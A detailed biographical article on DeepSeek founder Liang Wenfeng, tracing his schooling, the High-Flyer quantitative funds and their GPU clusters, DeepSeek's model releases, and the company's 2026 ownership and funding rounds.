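# Liang Wenfeng: his career from Zhejiang University to High-Flyer and DeepSeek

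## Education and first trading experiments, 1985 to 2015

Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋, born 1985) is a Chinese engineer who runs DeepSeek, the AI company he founded in Hangzhou in 2023. He had earlier co-founded High-Flyer, a group of investment firms in the same city that use computers to trade. In July 2026, The Straits Times reported that Bloomberg estimated his fortune at US$36 billion, well above those of the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude (*DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world’s richest creator of AI models*, 2026). By November, Bloomberg's estimate had reached US$55 billion.

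Five terms recur in accounts of Liang's work. A quantitative fund is an investment fund in which computer models, rather than a human manager, choose the trades. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, which makes it the standard tool for training and running AI models. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. A model has open weights if its developer publishes its learned parameters, so that anyone can download and run it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Liang's stated goal is to build one.

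### A village near Zhanjiang

Liang grew up in Mililing, a farming village in Wuchuan, a small city in the Zhanjiang area on the southern coast of Guangdong province. The village has fewer than 700 residents, according to The Times of India, cited in Ngo (2025), *From gifted student to billionaire CEO*. The fullest description of it is in a Financial Times profile from January 2025, which the Argentine newspaper El Cronista ran in Spanish as *Quién es Liang Wenfeng, el fundador de DeepSeek*. Villagers said his parents were teachers, as his grandfather had been. Other press accounts specify that his parents taught primary school. One neighbour, also a Liang but no relation, called Mililing a village "of a thousand Liangs" and remembered that the boy left very young to go to school. A teacher at the secondary school in the nearby town recalled a mild, well-behaved pupil in a class of 50 who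 was good at his work, "especially in mathematics", and liked comics.

Fan and Ke report in *Meet DeepSeek's founder* that Liang taught himself calculus in junior high school. The Economist's profile, *Flying high* (2025), cites a former instructor who claimed that he had mastered university-level mathematics in middle school. These accounts all date from the weeks in early 2025 when DeepSeek had just made him famous, and when former teachers were most likely to remember him as a prodigy. He was certainly strong in mathematics, but the evidence for how far ahead he was comes from memory.

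His result in the gaokao, the national university entrance examination, has also grown in the retelling. *DeepSeek霸屏 谁是“大赢家”* (2025), a Chongqing newspaper article, reports that he placed first at his school, Wuchuan No. 1 Middle School. Its headline calls him a gaokao *zhuangyuan*, a title normally used for the top scorer in a city or province, and other press accounts credit him with the best result in Zhanjiang. The school claim is safer because it would also be true if he had placed first in Zhanjiang. In 2002, at 17, he enrolled at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, according to Lazarus (2025), *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek …*, and most other profiles.

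### Zhejiang University, 2002 to 2010

Liang studied electronic information engineering, which covers circuits, signals and the software that runs on them. The best account of these years comes from an anonymous fellow student on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. An English translation appeared on the forum LessWrong as *What kind of person is DeepSeek’s founder, Liang Wenfeng*. The writer was in Liang's year and programme but in a different class and dormitory, and admits that the impressions are "limited and fragmented".

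In his second year, while other students did their homework, Liang taught himself digital and analogue circuits and built things. He turned an ordinary guitar into an electric one whose sound effects he could control from a computer, and did the circuit board, the microcontroller code and the on-screen interface himself. He rarely went to lectures, and lost marks because lecturers used them to tell students what the examination would cover. His grades were in the upper middle of the range, below the top 5 percent or so of students whom the university admitted to graduate study without a further examination.

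In the summer after his third year, however, Liang and two classmates entered the National Undergraduate Electronics Design Contest and won a national first prize, which qualified all three for a graduate place. The organisers announced the prizes in October, after the university's deadline for that round, so Liang had to start a year late. The classmate therefore dates the bachelor's degree to 2002–2006 and the master's to 2007–2010, and believes that Liang spent the year between them building electronic sensor systems, possibly for marine navigation.

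Standard biographies usually date his first degree to 2007, but four years from 2002 gives 2006. The contest explains the gap between the two dates. The Chongqing article says he won admission to the graduate programme in 2006, which also fits, since he would have taken up the place the following year. The better date is 2006, although the evidence includes an anonymous post rather than a university record.

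Liang completed his master's degree in information and communication engineering in 2010 under Xiang Zhiyu, then an associate professor working on machine vision, the branch of AI that gets computers to interpret images. He never studied abroad, which Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai magazine, emphasized by calling him purely home-grown.

### The camera problem

Liang wrote his thesis on tracking objects with a low-cost PTZ camera. The letters stand for pan, tilt and zoom: motors swing the camera left and right, tip it up and down, and change its magnification. The aim is for the camera to follow a moving object with nobody at the controls, and the work runs in a loop:

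1. The camera takes a frame.
2. A program decides which pixels belong to something that is moving.
3. The program measures how far that object lies from the centre of the picture.
4. It sends commands to the motors, so that the camera turns and the object comes back towards the middle.
5. The loop starts again, before the object can leave the frame.

With a fixed camera, finding the moving pixels is fairly easy. The program subtracts a stored picture of the empty scene from each new frame, and whatever is left has moved. This method fails when the camera turns, because every pixel changes. *Tracking Objects with Adaptive Feature Patches for PTZ Camera Visual Surveillance* (2010), a paper by other researchers from the year of Liang's thesis, lists the lack of a reliable background as one of the main difficulties, along with targets whose appearance and size change suddenly. Cheap equipment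 adds to the problem, because random flicker in a grainy picture can pass for movement.

A short journal article gives the core of Liang's approach. Liang and Xiang (2011), in *Algorithm of robust object tracking using PTZ camera*, start from the variance of the image over a run of frames. If a pixel has brightness values x₁ to xₙ in n successive frames, with mean m, its variance is

(1/n) × [(x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²].

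A pixel on a blank wall might read 100, 101, 99, 100, a variance of 0.5. If someone in a dark coat walks across it and the readings become 100, 100, 40, 40, the variance rises to 900. (The numbers in this paragraph are invented.) High variance indicates movement, but not always movement that matters. A pixel on a tree in the wind might read 100, 130, 90, 120, a variance of 250, so a single threshold of 200 for the whole picture would make the camera follow the leaves.

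Liang and Xiang dealt with this by having the program keep a map of past disturbance. The program gives each region of the picture a threshold based on how noisy that region has been, so the wall gets a low threshold and the tree a high one. With thresholds of 20 and 500, for example, the person in the coat sets off the detector in front of either the wall or the tree, but the leaves do not.

The number of frames also varies as the system runs. A long sequence helps to detect faint or slow motion, while a short one lets the program adjust quickly when the light changes or something moves fast. Long sequences take more computing, so the pair derived a quick way to calculate the variance over many frames. The usual method is to rewrite variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The program then needs only two running totals for each pixel, which it updates by adding the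 newest frame and dropping the oldest, so the amount of work stays the same however long the sequence is. Liang and Xiang reported that their system ran in real time, worked reliably and responded quickly.

All of this is hand-designed statistics, in which a person chooses what to measure and the program tunes the thresholds. It is very different from the large neural networks DeepSeek later trained. The article is also a rare first-hand source on Liang. Its author note confirms that he was born in 1985, came from Zhanjiang and did research in machine vision as a master's student.

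### From cameras to markets

Accounts differ on when Liang began to work on trading. Chinese press reports put the start in 2008, during the financial crisis, when he and some classmates collected market data and tried machine learning on it, using programs that find patterns in past prices to predict new ones without judging the companies themselves. Fan and Ke also say he developed stock-picking algorithms at university. El Cronista and Lazarus place the start after he graduated in 2010. Both versions could be true if the students gathered data and tested ideas before anyone traded seriously, but none of these accounts cites a trading record from either period.

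Liang is also said to have started with 80,000 yuan in capital. The profiles in The Economist, Fortune and El Cronista do not include this figure, and it is hearsay without a statement from Liang or an account book to support it.

Liang's own account comes mostly from a single interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (Yu, 2023). Yu interviewed him for the Chinese business outlet Waves and described it as his first public interview after more than ten years in business. She wrote that as early as 2008 he was convinced that "AI will definitely change the world", when few people took the idea seriously. After graduating, while his peers became programmers at large companies, he rented a cheap flat in Chengdu, in western China, and repeatedly failed to break into other fields before he reached finance.

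Yu tells the Chengdu story in her own words in her introduction. Liang himself said less about it, telling her that "we tried a lot of fields before getting our big break in finance". He did not name the fields, and his "we" does not quite fit the description of a man alone in a rented flat. He also told her that he and his core team had started with no quantitative experience. This is hard to reconcile with a student trading group that was already doing serious business in 2008, though he may only have meant that none of them had worked at a fund.

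*Flying high* instead says that Liang and several classmates stayed in Hangzhou after their studies and experimented with trading models there, in a city full of young internet companies such as Alibaba. El Cronista names no city and says he traded on his own before he set up a fund. Perhaps he spent time in both places. Yu spoke to him, which gives the Chengdu story some weight, but she gives no dates for it.

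The thin record for 2010 to 2013 consists of one sentence from Liang, one paragraph from a journalist who met him, and some brief, partly conflicting lines in profiles that other reporters wrote more than a decade later. The journal article came out in March 2011, but it reports his student work. None of these sources names an employer, a product or a client. Fan and Ke say he graduated in 2013, which leaves no gap between his studies and the end of this period.

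Liang told Yu that for people inside the field, the new era began in 2012 with AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images with far fewer errors than its rivals. AlexNet transformed the subject he had studied, two years after he left it with a thesis based on older methods.

In the best-known story about Liang's early career, he turned down an invitation from the future founder of the drone maker DJI. Yu mentions in passing that a "similarly crazy friend" wanted Liang to join a team building flying machines in one of Shenzhen's urban villages, the crowded former farming settlements that the city has grown around. People thought the project was nonsense, but the friend went on to found DJI. In later retellings, the friend is named as Wang Tao, the invitation is an offer to co-found the company, and Liang declines because he wants to apply AI to financial markets. Yu gives no reason for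 Liang's refusal and does not quote him on it. DJI dates from 2006, two years before the earliest reports of Liang collecting market data, so if the offer really was to co-found the company, the financial motive looks like a later addition. The story is best treated as secondhand but plausible in outline.

### Yakebi, 2013

Liang's career is better documented from 2013, when he set up Hangzhou Yakebi Investment Management. Yakebi (雅克比) is the Chinese rendering of Jacobi, after the nineteenth-century German mathematician Carl Jacobi.

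Sources disagree on who founded it with him. Lazarus calls it his first solo venture. The Chongqing article *DeepSeek霸屏* names one co-founder, his university classmate Xu Jin, while *Flying high* says Liang and three classmates started it together to make money from models they had already built. The Chongqing version is the most credible because it gives the company's full name and names a partner, and Xu Jin later held a stake in High-Flyer's main firm as well. A solo venture is therefore unlikely, and Liang may have had other partners besides Xu.

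None of these accounts reports what Yakebi traded, how much money it used or what results it had. It soon stopped being Liang's main vehicle, as he and his university friends started the first of the High-Flyer companies in 2015.

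## High-Flyer: a hedge fund run by machine learning

### Two companies, 2015 and 2016

Sources give both 2015 and 2016 for the founding of High-Flyer because there were two companies. In 2015, Liang and Xu Jin, his partner in Yakebi, set up Hangzhou Huanfang Technology. *Huanfang* (幻方) is Chinese for a magic square, a grid of numbers in which every row and column adds up to the same total. The company is now called Zhejiang Jiuzhang Asset Management, or Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management in English. In February 2016, Liang, Xu and Zheng Dawei, all engineers from Zhejiang University, founded the Ningbo High-Flyer Quantitative Investment Management Partnership. It is registered in Ningbo, a port east of Hangzhou, but its main office is in Hangzhou.

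High-Flyer lists both as regulated fund managers, one since 2015 and the other since 2016, so 2015 is the better starting date for the group. Elsewhere it dates its trading team to 2008, counting the student experiments.

Nearly all of China's other leading quantitative funds had founders who had worked at American or European hedge funds, according to Yu. Liang told her that High-Flyer filled its core technical posts mainly with people who had graduated within the past year or two. Even its two main salespeople were newcomers. One had worked in the German machinery trade and the other had written software for a brokerage. They sold the funds directly to investors, so High-Flyer kept more of the profit.

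### How the fund trades

The fullest account of High-Flyer's methods is Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*, a translated interview with the firm's chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe. High-Flyer's system uses three kinds of data: share prices and trading volumes, economic figures for the whole market, and "alternative" data from outside the usual financial sources. A model uses these to forecast how each share's price will move over a set period. Software then builds a portfolio from the forecasts and places the orders.

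In an invented example, the model predicts that share A will beat the market by 0.5% over the next few days and that share B will beat it by 0.1%. Buying and later selling either one costs 0.2%, so the program buys only A. Lu said the profits came mostly from price swings in a market full of private investors, who often trade on emotion.

At first the forecasts came mainly from linear models, which multiply each signal by a fixed weight and add up the results. These models have trouble with signals that matter only in combination. For example, shares that jump on heavy trading might tend to keep rising, while those that jump on light trading tend to fall back. A single weight for "jumped yesterday" would average the two cases and be wrong about both. A deep neural network, which passes the data through many layers of calculation, can learn the two cases separately, but training it takes far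 more computing power.

High-Flyer took its first share position based on a deep-learning model, calculated on GPUs, on 21 October 2016. It says that almost all its strategies used AI by the end of 2017. Lu put the full changeover in 2018, a small difference that may depend on what counts as full. Both dates come from the firm, which had an interest in presenting itself as an early user of AI.

High-Flyer sold two kinds of fund based on the same share-picking model. Its index-enhanced funds held shares and aimed to beat a stock index, so their investors also took the market's gains and losses. Its hedged funds, also called market-neutral, used derivatives to cancel out the market's movement and keep only the excess return, which is the difference between the chosen shares' return and the index's. If the index falls 10% in a year and the chosen shares fall 4%, the index-enhanced fund loses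 4% and the hedged fund gains about 6%, before costs.

### The 2019 speech and the Simons preface

On 30 August 2019, Liang told investors at an awards event for Chinese private funds that a fund was quantitative if a program, rather than a person, made its investment decisions. Such a firm still employed traders and researchers, he said, but its portfolio manager was "essentially a cluster of servers", in the translation by Geopolitechs. He rejected the usual definitions, which relied on automated trading or quantitative research, because many quantitative firms placed orders by hand, many traditional funds had automated systems, and almost everyone did some quantitative research.

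Liang acknowledged that quantitative funds profited by taking money that human traders used to make, especially those who traded on patterns in price charts. He claimed that the industry's ability doubled every 18 months, like the number of transistors on a chip under Moore's Law. Returns had stayed flat, he said, because the market was becoming harder to beat at the same pace. This explanation is plausible, but he gave no measure of ability apart from returns, so nobody could check the rate of doubling.

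The competition was intense. Firms saw each other's results every week, and clients telephoned as soon as a fund fell behind. A year in which a fund beat the index by less than 25% counted as poor. (The English translation has "underperform" here, but the context makes the meaning clear.)

Liang expected the next gains to come from running several strategies on the same money. A fund with 4 billion yuan could give 1 billion to each of four models, but it would earn only the average of their returns. He wanted all four models, combined into a single strategy, to work on the whole 4 billion. This was expensive because each model needed its own team, so he predicted that the business would concentrate in a few large firms. He also thought that in three to five years programs would start to replace investors who study companies' finances. Large Chinese quantitative firms managed 10 to 20 billion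 yuan each at the time, and he thought a top one should be able to manage 200 to 300 billion.

Liang's model for such a firm was Renaissance Technologies, the American hedge fund founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. He wrote the preface to the Chinese edition of *The Man Who Solved the Market*, a book about Simons by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, according to MoneyWeek's *Deepseek's Liang Wenfeng*. Liang wrote that whenever he had difficulty at work, he thought of Simons's words: "There must be a way to model prices." Renaissance averaged returns of about 66% a year for decades, according to Zuckerman's article *The Guy Behind DeepSeek Blurbed My Book* (2025).

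### From one GPU to 10,000

Liang told Yu that High-Flyer went from one GPU to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. It rented space in commercial data centres until it had a few hundred GPUs and then built its own server room.

Sources date the first big cluster, Fire-Flyer I, to either 2019 or 2020. According to High-Flyer's own timeline, in 2019 it registered a research company, High-Flyer AI, whose engineers built a cluster of 500 GPUs. By the next year the cluster had 1,100 GPUs and had cost about 200 million yuan in total. High-Flyer retired it in 2021 after 18 months, which fits a start in 2020. Fire-Flyer I is therefore better described as begun in 2019 and completed in 2020. Liang's figure of "1,000 in 2019" is rounded and slightly early.

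Fire-Flyer II followed in 2021, for about 1 billion yuan. An, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, describe it in detail, and Liang is one of the authors. It has 10,000 A100 GPUs, made by the American company Nvidia, in about 1,250 servers of eight GPUs each, plus nearly 200 storage servers. Nvidia sold its own ready-made server for this work, the DGX-A100, with fast direct links between the GPUs. High-Flyer chose the cheaper version of the A100, which fits into a standard expansion slot (PCIe), and made up for the slower connections with its own software. The paper compares the result with a DGX cluster of the same size:

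| | Fire-Flyer II | DGX-A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on basic AI calculations | 83% | 100% |
| Price of one server | 60% | 100% |
| Power use of one server | 2,500 watts | 4,200 watts |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Total price, servers and network | about 50% | 100% |

Per yuan spent on servers, Fire-Flyer II did 1.38 times as much work (0.83 divided by 0.60). The builders made this comparison themselves, and it leaves out the cost of their engineers' time. The slower links mattered because GPUs that train one model together each process a share of the data and must then add up their results before the next step. High-Flyer wrote a program, HFReduce, to do this addition on the servers' ordinary processors while the GPUs keep calculating.

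The cluster probably did not have all 10,000 GPUs running in 2021. High-Flyer reports 56.74 million GPU hours for 2022, with the machines in use at least 96% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would have totaled about 84 million hours, so the average for the year was closer to 6,700 GPUs. High-Flyer also says it doubled the cluster's capacity in 2022 by linking a second large network switch to the first. It most likely installed the GPUs in two stages.

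*Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (Ma, 2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, before the United States restricted their export to China in October 2022. One business partner remembered "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted 10,000 chips to train his own models but could not explain why, beyond saying that it would change the game. According to the Chinese business press, no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs by 2023.

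Liang attributed the purchases mainly to curiosity about the limits of AI. He told Yu that "just a few cards would be enough" for purely quantitative investing, and compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play.

The firm's earlier statements do not support the part about a few cards. High-Flyer says it hit a computing bottleneck around 2018, when single machines could no longer train its trading models. In 2020 Lu told investors that the new computing power sped up strategy development and would allow faster trading. Trading gave High-Flyer a good reason to own hundreds of GPUs, and perhaps the 1,100 in Fire-Flyer I, but 10,000 are much harder to justify that way. In 2022 High-Flyer gave 27% of its GPU hours, which it described as idle capacity, to supporting research. Liang's explanation therefore fits the second cluster far better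 than the first.

### Growing too fast

A trading strategy can handle only so much money, because a fund whose orders make up too large a share of the day's trading moves prices against itself. Lu estimated in June 2020 that High-Flyer's strategies could handle a little over 50 billion yuan. He expected to raise the limit, but in 2021 the firm's assets passed 100 billion yuan (about US$15 billion). High-Flyer then closed its funds to new money.

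For several years High-Flyer's funds had beaten their benchmarks by 20 to 50 percentage points. In December 2021 the firm publicly apologised to investors after more than 100 of its products fell by over 10%. It said its models had chosen sound shares but timed the trades badly, and had taken on more risk when the market became volatile. It also admitted that it had grown too quickly, which left too much money following similar trades. Lu's estimate from the year before makes this last point convincing. In March 2022 High-Flyer took the unusual step of advising clients who could not tolerate large swings to withdraw their money.

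### The squeeze of 2024

The next setback hit the whole industry in early February 2024, when shares in small companies fell. Many quantitative funds held these shares, some of them bought with borrowed money, and when they all tried to sell at once there were too few buyers. In March the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Pekingnology, reported that High-Flyer's funds had lost an average of 9.5% so far that year. They had returned an average of 13% a year since 2016.

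The authorities tightened control at the same time. On 19 February the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges froze the accounts of a rival, Ningbo Lingjun, for three days because it had sold about US$360 million of shares in less than a minute. The Express Tribune reported that regulators also curbed short-selling and high-frequency trading, and that quantitative funds in mainland shares lost an average of 8.6% in the first half of the year. In July, High-Flyer publicly defended the industry against calls for a ban, arguing that it reduced irrational price swings by trading against them.

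In October 2024 High-Flyer told investors that it would close its market-neutral products. Such a fund might, for example, hold 100 million yuan of shares and sell short 100 million yuan of index futures, contracts that make money for the seller when the index falls and lose money when it rises.

- The index and the futures fall 10%, but the fund's well-chosen shares fall only 8%. The fund loses 8 million on the shares, makes 10 million on the futures, and is 2 million ahead.
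- The index and the futures rise 10% and the shares rise 12%. The fund makes 12 million, loses 10 million, and is again 2 million ahead.
- The government announces a stimulus. Buyers rush into futures, which jump 25%, while the fund's shares rise only 20%. The fund makes 20 million, loses 25 million, and is 5 million behind.

The third case also creates a shortage of cash. The fund has to cover the 25 million loss on its futures immediately, but its 20 million gain is on shares it has not sold. If it cannot pay, its broker closes the short position by buying futures. This buying pushes the futures price up further and increases the losses of every other fund in the same position, which traders call a short squeeze.

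Something like this happened in late September 2024. The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose 27%, and quantitative funds, whose holdings were often more spread out than the index, could not keep up, as Hedgeweek's *China quants lose ground as market shifts challenge models* reports. High-Flyer's market-neutral strategy lost only about 1.8% in the last six trading days of September and regained 0.7% in the first week after the October holiday, according to Bloomberg's *Top China Quant Winds Down Strategy Pummeled by Market Rally* (2024). The firm had enough cash to avoid forced sales. It had also been shrinking its market-neutral products for two years, so that they held less than 1 billion yuan of shares, and 98% of its assets were already in funds that only bought shares. The squeeze at most hastened the products' end. High-Flyer said it was closing them because future returns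 would disappoint investors and because it was confident in China's markets.

### Recovery, and who runs the firm

High-Flyer's funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). Among Chinese quantitative firms managing more than 10 billion yuan, only Ningbo Lingjun did better. A rising market explains part of the result, since Chinese quantitative funds that only bought shares gained 35% on average. The rankings cover only products whose managers share their figures.

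Holding shares without a hedge hurt High-Flyer in July 2026. *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%* (李, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, reported that all nine High-Flyer products on a public ranking site lost more than 20% that month and that eight were down for the year. The losses erased gains of roughly a quarter from the first half of the year. Fund managers blamed crowded trades and a sudden reversal in the shares that had been rising fastest. High-Flyer did worse than some rivals, including Jiukun, where one fund lost about 11% in the same month.

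Estimates of High-Flyer's size in mid-2026 differ widely. *百亿私募的“量化时刻”* (杨, 2026) places it in the top group of firms with more than 80 billion yuan. *从梁文锋到王琛* (徐, 2026) reports an industry estimate of close to 140 billion or more, which may include the firm's own capital as well as clients' money. The lower figure is easier to explain. High-Flyer managed just over 70 billion yuan in January and was closed to new investors, so a 25% gain would have brought it to nearly 90 billion before the July losses.

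Liang still owns a majority of the asset manager, according to Bloomberg, which does not give an exact percentage. The profits are therefore largely his, and they have helped to pay for DeepSeek. One Shanghai fund investor estimated High-Flyer's 2025 revenue at more than US$700 million, assuming it charged a 1% management fee and kept 20% of the gains. Lu, the chief executive, also known as Simon Lu, runs the firm day to day. In 2025 he ran eight of the ranked products and Xu Jin ran two, while Liang was not listed as the manager of any.

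## DeepSeek: founding, research and control

On 14 April 2023, High-Flyer announced that it would set up a research body to work on AGI. The new group would not trade stocks or build tools for the funds. On 17 July it became a separate company, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research, with Liang in charge. He is still its chief executive.

The hedge fund paid for everything at first, and the researchers used its Fire-Flyer clusters. Venture capital firms showed little interest because they saw no quick way to sell a stake in DeepSeek at a profit. Liang did not seek their money either. According to 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, his principles were not to take outside funding, list on the stock market or commercialise. DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026.

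### The models

In November 2023, DeepSeek released its first models, a programming assistant and a general language model. The language model's design closely followed that of Llama, the open model from the American company Meta. Neither model attracted much attention outside the field.

**V2** (May 2024) made DeepSeek known in China, mainly for its low price. The model has 236 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, but uses only 21 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This is possible because much of the network is divided into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. V2 also compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed, which takes up much of a GPU's memory. DeepSeek charged 1 yuan per million tokens of input and 2 yuan per million of output. Within weeks, ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu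 and Tencent had cut their prices. Alibaba cut one price by 97%, and Baidu made two of its models free.

**V3** (December 2024) has 671 billion parameters and became famous for a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek's technical report counts 2.664 million GPU hours for the main training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle long texts and 5,000 for the final tuning, and prices the total of 2.788 million hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. The main training took about 54 days on 2,048 H800s, a GPU that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with American export controls. According to the report, the cost figure excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and uses a rental price instead of the cost of buying the chips. The $5.576 million is therefore a fair estimate of the cost of one successful run, but not of developing V3.

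The release of R1 on 20 January 2025 made Liang famous abroad. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before it answers. DeepSeek started from V3 and gave it problems with answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics and coding. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and training made the above-average ones more likely. If four of 16 answers are correct and each correct answer earns one point, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. This method does not require people to show the model how to reason. DeepSeek published the weights under a licence that allows anyone to use them commercially. By 27 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17% that day.

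**V4** came out as a preview on 24 April 2026, after several updates to V3. It had two sizes, Flash with 284 billion parameters and Pro with 1.6 trillion, and both could process a million tokens at once, enough for several long novels. The finished versions followed on 31 July and 13 August.

V4-Pro was the flagship only briefly. On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash, a 552-billion-parameter model with a new design, and announced that it would phase out V4-Pro because the smaller model was better, faster and cheaper to run. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, which suits AI agents because they tend to read far more than they write. It beat V4-Pro on DeepSeek's own tests but trailed the best closed American models on graduate-level science questions, as 刘 (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*.

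DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, and a larger V4.1-Pro seems to be close. In early November, 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was quietly testing V4.1-Pro on some users, and that one developer had seen the score on his private set of 50 tasks rise from 24 to 32. This evidence is thin because the developer inferred from the model's behaviour that it was new.

### Liang's name on the papers

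Liang is an author of most of DeepSeek's main papers. The most prominent, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. R1 was the first major large language model to go through peer review. A test version, trained without any worked examples of reasoning, improved its score on problems from an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek disclosed that turning V3 into R1 had cost about $294,000 in computing, on top of the cost of V3.

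The review addressed whether R1 had learned by copying OpenAI's models. DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained on their output, although the web pages used for V3 contained some AI-written text. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude for training.

Liang is a corresponding author of the *Nature* paper. A corresponding author deals with the journal, answers readers' questions and vouches for the work, but need not have done most of it. The January 2025 preprint divides its long author list into core contributors and other contributors, and Liang is in the second group. The names are in alphabetical order by first name, so his place within that group doesn't show how much he contributed.

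The papers by smaller teams suggest closer involvement. One of them is *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, from January 2026, which introduced a method called Engram. A language model normally has to work out even a fixed phrase such as "New York City" through several layers of calculation, every time it comes up. Engram gives it something closer to a dictionary:

1. The program takes the last two or three tokens of the text.
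2. A fixed formula, called a hash, turns them into a row number in a very large table.
3. The program fetches the list of numbers stored in that row, which training has filled in.
4. The model decides from the context how much of this to add to its own calculation.

The lookup takes the same time however large the table is, so the model can store more without doing much more arithmetic. The table can also be kept in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than GPU memory.

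Liang is listed last of the 14 authors. In computer science, the last author is often the senior person who guided or funded the project. He is also last on DeepSeek's early papers about its coding model and its mixture-of-experts design. He may have directed the research, or he may have been named on important papers as a courtesy to the head of the laboratory. None of these papers credits him with a particular idea, experiment or piece of code.

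The best evidence that Liang does more than put his name on DeepSeek's papers comes from Yu, the journalist who interviewed him in 2023 and again in 2024. After the second interview, she wrote that he read papers, wrote code and joined group discussions every day, like the other researchers. His student work on cameras also shows that he could do his own research. He almost certainly takes part in DeepSeek's research and chooses much of its direction, but it is unknown how many of its technical ideas were his.

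### Ownership before the first outside money

Until April 2026, Liang held 1% of DeepSeek directly, and Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership he controlled, held the other 99%. Estimates from 2025 put his combined direct and indirect share at about 84%. News reports often say that High-Flyer owns DeepSeek, but High-Flyer funded the company without directly holding shares in it during that period.

In April 2026 the company raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan. Registered capital is the nominal sum that Chinese companies use to divide ownership, and it is a poor guide to a company's worth. Afterwards Liang held 34% directly and controlled 84.3% in all, according to DoNews, a Chinese technology site. He seems to have taken up the whole increase, since 34% of 15 million is 5.1 million yuan, which is the new 5 million plus the 100,000 he had before.

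His total share therefore hardly changed, but he now held much more of it in his own name. Chinese company law requires a two-thirds majority to change a company's charter, alter its capital or merge it, so anyone with more than a third of the votes can block these decisions. Liang's 34% gave him a veto that did not depend on any partnership. The timing makes sense, because DeepSeek was about to let in outside investors.

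### The first round, June 2026

DeepSeek started raising money in April and closed the round in June. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang was the largest investor in the company, with around 20 billion yuan of his own money. The largest outside investors were Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and CATL, the world's largest maker of electric car batteries.

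华尔街见闻 put the company's pre-money value (its value before the investment) at about 367.5 billion yuan. A round of 50 billion raised that to about 417.5 billion, so investors in the round bought about 12% of the company. Liang bought nearly 5% with his 20 billion, and the outsiders bought about 7%. The table shows each investor's share, calculated from the slightly more exact amounts in 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026).

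| Investor | Billion yuan | Share of DeepSeek bought |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | 4.8% |
| Tencent | 10 | 2.4% |
| CATL and its funds | 5 | 1.2% |
| NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital (3 each) | 12 | 2.9% |
| Loyal Valley and Shixiang (1.5 each) | 3 | 0.7% |
| National AI industry investment fund | 0.98 | 0.2% |
| Total | about 51 | 12.2% |

Other reports value the company at 330 to 400 billion yuan after the round. The most specific figure, 367.5 billion before the round, roughly agrees with the 400 billion a source gave Jiang. At a lower value, the outsiders would have received slightly more of the company, but still less than a tenth.

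The investors also accepted unusual terms. All except the national fund put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, and received no votes. They cannot sell for five years. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek Financing Story*, adds that DeepSeek first asked for at least 5 billion yuan from each investor and lowered the minimum to 1.5 billion when few Chinese funds could pay that much. In this account, Liang's firmest condition was that investors must not hire away his staff or encourage them to start their own companies. Liu relied on unnamed people close to the deal, so these details are less certain than the amounts.

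### How the partnerships work

In a Chinese limited partnership, the limited partners supply the money and share in the gains. A general partner runs the partnership and casts its votes in any company the partnership owns, and can do this while investing almost no money of its own.

DeepSeek's outside investors are limited partners in one of two partnerships, one for each funding round. The general partner of both is Hangzhou Chengce, a small firm 99% owned by Liang. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that when the second group of investors joined, Liang gave up his personal place in the new partnership and Chengce's share of its capital dropped from 83.33% to 0.0001%. Chengce stayed on as manager, so Liang kept the votes.

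### The second round and the July pause

DeepSeek went back to investors within weeks, and by mid-July it was discussing a second round at a much higher price. Then a transcript of Liang's May meeting with investors leaked, and his remarks about China's lag behind the United States spread widely online.

Fan and Li (2026) reported on 25 July, in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, that DeepSeek had told some prospective investors it would not sign agreements in the coming days as planned. People familiar with the matter said the pause was partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports. DeepSeek did not comment.

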